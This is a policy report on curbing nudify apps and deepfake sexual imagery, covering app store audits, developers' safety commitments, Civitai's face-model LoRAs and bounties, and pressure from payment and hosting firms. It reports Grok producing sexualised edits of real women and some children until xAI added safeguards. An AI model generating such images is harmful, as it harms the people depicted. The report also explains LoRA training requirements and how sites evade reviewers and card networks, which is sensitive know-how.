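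Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested a whole category of apps, the face-swap apps that people use to put a friend's face in a film scene. This avoided the bias of searching for "undress", which naturally turns up the worst apps. Of 155 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores, 109 could make deepfake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Many of these apps were probably never meant for abuse. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that nobody involved, from the app developers to the stores, was taking the necessary precautions.

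### The request to remove X and Grok

The January audit came out during the scandal over Grok's pictures of women in bikinis. Three Democratic senators, Ben Ray Luján, Ron Wyden and Ed Markey, had urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, in an appeal that Ding and colleagues cite. A coalition of women's and advocacy groups made the same request.

The stores kept both apps. By the time TTP published its audit on 27 January, X had promised to stop Grok from editing images of people to put them in revealing clothes. The threat of removal may have contributed to that promise, but Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had also opened investigations, so it is hard to credit the senators in particular.

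The Grok app refused to undress women when TTP tested it in April. Uncensored AI, another app in Apple's store, sent its pictures to xAI for processing and produced a topless image on request. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and tightened the settings.

### Blocked words and hidden features

The app stores got stricter during 2026. ISD still found nudify apps easily in March, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Despite the headline, the letters were demands, not court orders. Chiu relied on Californian law against knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the creation of deepfake pornography, and argued that the stores had kept processing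 payments after repeated warnings. The letters threatened civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to respond, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps.

By the autumn both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) avoided the block by searching for blander phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI try on". It set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and tested the first 15 apps for each search. TTP's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) counted 135 nudify apps that these accounts could reach. TTP used more search terms and looked further down the results than it had in January, so the higher count doesn't mean the problem had doubled.

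Parental controls made little difference because they rely on an app's age rating, which is based on the developer's own description. Apps that Apple and Google removed from their stores kept working on the test phones.

Three days after TTP asked Apple for comment, the company changed its rules, which now prohibit apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and are stricter about hidden features. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and had restricted related search terms.

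Hidden features are the harder problem, as an investigation by the non-profit group AI Forensics showed in November. One app in Google's store offered new hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it directly from the store. People who came through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could see a different interface for making sexual images. A reviewer who opens such an app sees only the harmless version. Apple said that the apps complied with its rules when it approved them, and that developers later replaced the web content the apps displayed, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*.

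The researchers traced 444 connected apps, but these were never all available at once. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that 27 were available from Google and 21 from Apple on 11 September. Apple removed 19 after WIRED magazine gave it the web domains involved. Google had removed most of the network's apps before WIRED asked.

Advertising let this network reach customers without showing its real product in the stores. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January that fitted the network's pattern. Meta bans the promotion of nudify apps, and said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Google has had similar trouble enforcing its own ban. In one week in 2024, Indicator's searches for undressing tools brought up 15 different advertisements for them. Display advertising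 accounted for under 3% of visits to the ten sites ISD studied, but that still came to 4.4 million visits in three months.

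## AI developers, payment firms and hosts: restricting the tools themselves

A nudify site removed from search results still works for anyone who knows its address. Shutting it down requires action from the developer of its AI model, the firm that processes its payments or the company that hosts it.

### The Safety by Design commitments

AI developers' best-known promises about sexual images concern children. Thorn (2024), a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, announced the Safety by Design commitments on 23 April 2024. The first nine companies to sign were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI, the film-effects company Metaphysic and the model-sharing site Civitai. Amazon also signed that month, and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July, according to an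 updated announcement from Thorn (2024). Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site, helped write the paper behind the commitments but is not among the eleven signatories.

The principles cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance. During development, companies should remove CSAM from the training data and guard against the model combining innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. At deployment, they should block abusive requests and results, and assess models before hosting them. During maintenance, they should remove both nudify services and models built to produce CSAM from their platforms and search results.

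These measures protect adults only where they happen to restrict sexual images of everyone:

| Measure | Does it hinder deepfakes of adults? |
|---|---|
| Match training data and uploads against lists of known CSAM | No. The lists cover only images of children |
| Keep children and adult sexual content out of the same training data | Only if the company removes the sexual content. If it removes the children, the model can still draw nude adults |
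| Block requests for sexual images of children | No, unless the company blocks sexual requests about anyone |
| Mark images as AI-generated | It may help to prove that a picture is fake, but nobody is prevented from making it |
| Remove nudify tools | Yes. A tool that undresses children usually undresses adults too |

According to *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), OpenAI uses software to predict whether a picture shows a minor, and restricts edits if it does. This doesn't protect adults. Mistral AI removes all nudity from its training images, which would make an image generator worse at faking nudes of anyone, but Mistral uses an image generator from Black Forest Labs rather than making its own. Black Forest Labs is not a signatory, and Mistral had yet to confirm what safeguards Black Forest Labs used.

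### What the signatories reported

The signatories also agreed to publish their progress. Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke chose to report every quarter, and the others once a year. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) records updated figures but no new progress from Civitai and Metaphysic for August to October 2024. Metaphysic was busy raising money, and Civitai said other work had taken priority.

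The annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey or point to documents they had already published, as Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI did. Thorn didn't audit any of this information. It assessed what a company had left undone only if the company agreed, so the report describes Civitai's gaps at length, while its entries on training data and model hosting list no gaps for Google, Meta or OpenAI, though these companies may have had some.

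Civitai, which reported the largest numbers, detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexual material involving children, removed 258 models built to produce CSAM and stopped 380 attempts to upload such models. Invoke detected 3,302 prompts. Google found more than 600 apparent CSAM files that users had uploaded to its AI products in 2024, and Anthropic found 859 over the reporting period. People keep trying and the filters catch many attempts, but nobody knows how many got through. Civitai said its detectors for generated images were 75% to 80% accurate.

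The gaps matter more for adults. Civitai didn't test new models for their ability to produce CSAM before hosting them, and had no consistent way to find nudify tools, though it had removed 19. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a 2025 study, suggests that this was a modest effort. It found that in January 2025 one of the site's 30 most popular add-on models had "nudify" in its name and more than 360,000 downloads. Metaphysic still hadn't begun regularly testing whether its models could produce CSAM. Civitai and Invoke marked their images with metadata, which users can remove.

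Thorn's own summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), describes model-sharing sites and search engines as "untapped chokepoints". It also warns that developers have no meaningful safeguards against people using AI coding tools to build nudifiers. Thorn published both documents in October 2025 and doesn't seem to have issued a second annual report since.

### The White House commitments

On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced voluntary commitments against CSAM and intimate images of adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training AI, promised to source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from such images. All except Common Crawl also promised to test their models for abusive output and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

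Removing nudes is the most useful of these promises for adults, but the wording lets each company decide when removal is appropriate, and the announcement set no timetable for reporting progress. Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion models anyone can download and modify, didn't sign.

Stability AI acted later, and from 31 July 2025 it banned the use of its models to generate sexually explicit content, whether or not the person shown was real. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that its online image generator would no longer offer Stability AI's core models. A person who already had Stable Diffusion on a home computer could ignore the new terms, and Stability AI would have no way of knowing.

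### Grok: a developer outside both agreements

xAI signed neither set of commitments. Some of the sexualised images that its chatbot Grok made of real people showed children.

ISD searched X for prompts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, and found more than 428,000 posted between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. The total counts requests, not images, and some had nothing to do with nudity, such as one asking Grok to put a woman in a niqab. Many others appeared in threads that grew steadily more degrading.

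The first response limited the feature on X to paying subscribers but didn't restrict what they could make. On 14 January, xAI added safeguards against edits that undress people. Grok then appeared to stop complying, though users still posted over 33,000 such requests in February and over 15,000 in March. The decline suggests that most people give up when the tool refuses, but the publicity had also faded by then. In late March, ISD still found sexualised pictures on X that Grok had made in December.

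If xAI had signed, it would have faced no penalty for breaking its commitments. Still, it added the safeguards within about two weeks of the surge, so it could presumably have added them before people started using the feature this way.

### What a signatory allowed

Civitai signed the Safety by Design commitments but still became the main source of downloadable deepfake models. Most of these are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-ons that let an existing image model generate something new, such as a particular woman's face.

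An image model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weights. Training a LoRA leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to them, giving *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and columns, it holds a million numbers, but the add-on needs only 16,000 if *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows. Training therefore takes little computing power. *Deepfakes on Demand* found tutorials and model descriptions that listed requirements as low as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

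LoRAs also make developers' promise to remove nudes from training data less effective, because one add-on can supply the nudity that the developer took out and another can supply a person's face.

Civitai barred users from posting sexual images of real people, but they could post a model of a real person with a non-sexual sample picture. Anyone who downloaded the model could then make any images with it, including sexual ones. Some creators hinted at this purpose in their tags. Of the 34,439 models tagged "celebrity", 4,998 were also tagged "sexy". Civitai did ban models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and *Deepfakes on Demand* found none, so the site could evidently enforce a rule against a type of model.

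Civitai also let users commission new models by offering a "bounty" in Buzz, the site's currency, which others competed to earn. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of these requests were openly sexual, but a LoRA made for an innocent request can later be used to produce nudes. Bounties with adult content of any kind averaged about $6.

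In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, but the requests continued. Ten of the 24 sexual requests lacked the site's notice reminding users that only non-sexual images of the person were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues had only one person check the labels, to limit exposure to graphic material, so a few may be wrong.

### How payment firms changed Civitai's rules

A website that accepts cards needs an account with a payment processor, such as Stripe. The processor works with a bank that connects the site to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The networks seldom deal with the website directly, but they set rules for the banks and can fine them when a site breaks those rules. Banks and processors therefore have good reason to drop a risky customer. Once they do, the site can't take cards for anything it sells, including lawful products.

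Civitai first responded to this pressure in spring 2025 by making models of real people harder to find and stopping creators from earning money on them (*Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, from the technology news site 404 Media). These steps weren't enough, and on 19 May Civitai told users that it would suspend card payments from 23 May because it had lost its processor (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

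On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, and called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the Take It Down Act, which had become law that week, and the EU's AI Act. But the payment partners had set the deadline, and Civitai said it had to finish within the week. Civitai had not adopted a full ban in more than a year as a signatory, but did so within days when payment firms required it.

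Many of the models survived the ban. Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their work, and users organised on Discord to save copies. They moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number that *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted. Hugging Face's rules forbade content that depicts people without their consent. Nobody can count the copies on private computers. The ban still made the models harder for newcomers to find. Tensor.Art, a rival site, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported.

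In August 2025, US attorneys general wrote to payment firms to press them to act against deepfake intimate images more generally.

### The cost to lawful adult content

Payment firms have long refused to serve legal sex work and pornography, and people who make such material fear that campaigns against deepfakes will give the firms another reason to refuse. The pressure on Civitai also led it to ban content depicting several fetishes that had nothing to do with real people. Fansly, where many adult performers sell subscriptions, effectively banned furry content, which features human-like animals, after processors classed some of it as simulated bestiality (404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*). Payment restrictions have also hurt independent video games. These decisions can cost people their income, and creators have little hope of appealing to a card network.

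The best approach is to restrict tools based on consent rather than sexual content. A rule against selling tools that undress real people would not affect furry art or games. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* similarly distinguishes those games from the Civitai models that people used to cause harm.

Stripe's record supports a narrower rule than a ban on all adult content and services. Stripe had such a ban, which excluded lawful sellers, yet 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non-consensual porn* found it doing business with Civitai, a site that people were using for abuse.

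A payment processor can easily apply a consent test to a site that advertises undressing women, but it can't check thousands of uploads to a general model-sharing site for consent. Civitai, one such site, ended up removing even family-friendly fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. It said it was working on ways to verify consent that might allow some likenesses back.

### Getting paid without a card network

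Nudify sites have found several ways to get around the banks. They charge as little as $1 a picture, often after a few free ones, so they depend on many small payments. ISD examined 181 sites and traced payments on 28 of them in detail. Some offered a familiar card checkout that sent the payment through a cryptocurrency firm, so the customer paid by card and the site received crypto. The site then doesn't need its own card account, and the bank may not learn what the customer bought.

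At least four of the 28 sites took Stars, the messaging app Telegram's in-app currency. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's app store, so two companies that ban nudify apps may handle the first step of the payment. Another site, with more than a million visitors a month, accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited "dealers" to collect money through their personal accounts on Cash App, Venmo and similar services. It advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for this work.

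Cash App and its sister company Square told the White House in 2024 that they were curbing payments to businesses that produce or publish image-based sexual abuse. ISD found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites, more than for any other processor. A logo or a line of code doesn't prove that Square handled any money. ISD found no evidence that the payment companies knew, though a processor could search such sites for its own name as easily as ISD did.

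Payment bans are still useful when sites accept cryptocurrency, because buying it is more trouble than typing in a card number and some casual customers will give up. That may be why so many sites pay for a checkout that looks like an ordinary card payment. The firms that convert these card payments into crypto still need the card networks, so they are a promising place to apply pressure.

### Withdrawing hosting and sign-in

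A host can switch off a nudify site's server, a domain registrar can suspend its address, and a delivery network such as Cloudflare can stop delivering its pages and withdraw its protection against attacks. Google can disable sign-in with Google accounts, which would make joining a site less convenient but wouldn't close it.

Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 nudify sites for Indicator in 2025. The sites' source code suggested that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, and 53 offered Google sign-in. ISD's 2026 survey found that 104 of 181 sites (58%) used Cloudflare and another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. A few firms could therefore disrupt most of the trade, although ISD again found no sign that they knew they were supporting nudify sites.

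The closure of MrDeepFakes shows how much one supplier can damage a site by withdrawing its service. The site's library and forum took years to build and are hard to replace.

A nudify business has much less to rebuild, because its operator needs a model, a web page and a way to take money, and can copy the page to a new address within hours. Many operators already keep spare addresses. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, including nine domains at a single IP address. The owners of four in five of the 181 domains hid their names, and one of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, with terms of service under Estonian law.

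If Cloudflare drops a nudify site, the operator can move to a competitor, so ISD recommends that providers act together. There was little sign of such coordination in 2025. Ten leading nudify sites drew over 10 million visits that October, 4% more than six months earlier, and six of them still let people sign in with a Google account, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).
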